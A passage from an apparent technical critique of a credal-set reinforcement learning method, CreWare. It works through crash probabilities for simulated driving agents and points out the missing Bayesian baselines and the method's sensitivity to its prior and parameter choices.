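The third agent applies the tail-loss rule to a credal set for each cell, using relative likelihood with $\alpha = 0.15$. After $k$ observations without a crash, the upper crash probability is $1 - \alpha^{1/k}$, which is 0.85 after one observation, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty. This agent took the detour at every $k$ and never crashed. It also never crashed on a larger map, where the shortcut crashes in about 13.5% of drives. The second agent became safe on that map only after 167 observations of each hazard cell.

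The suspicious cells in both maps are dangerous, so the experiments do not measure how much reward unnecessary caution loses. If the hazard cells on the small map were harmless, the shortcut would always yield 32. But after 50 crash-free observations of each cell, the credal set would still allow an 11% chance of a crash on the shortcut, and the agent would still choose the detour, which yields 14. The worst-case chance of a crash also grows with the length of the route. On the detour, where no car ever crashes, it is 4.6% with 1,000 observations per ordinary cell, but it would be 38% with only 100.

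The comparison also lacks a Bayesian agent. The paper describes a Bayesian method by Rigter and others as the closest to its own in reinforcement learning but does not test it on this task. Credal Bayesian deep learning was a baseline in the image experiments but not in the driving task, although its developers had applied it to driving and insulin control. All the results on CreWare come from the group that developed it, which also designed the triage and driving tasks, both small simulations.

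A simple calculation suggests that a Bayesian prior would also have protected the car. Under a flat prior, a cell's crash probability is 1/10 after eight crash-free observations and 1/22 after twenty, which gives the shortcut a 27% or 13% chance of a crash. Both exceed 10%, so the worst tenth of drives would all be crashes, and an agent that minimised CVaR would take the detour. An agent that maximised expected reward under the same prior would take the shortcut after eight crash-free observations, so the tail criterion is essential in either approach.

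Some priors would not keep the agent off the shortcut. If the prior had the weight of one observation and a mean crash probability of 1%, the agent would estimate the shortcut's risk at 0.3% after eight crash-free observations and drive into the hazard. The credal agent's choice similarly depends on $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.95$, the value used for the images, its upper crash probability for the shortcut would be only 1.9% after eight crash-free observations, and it would also take the shortcut.
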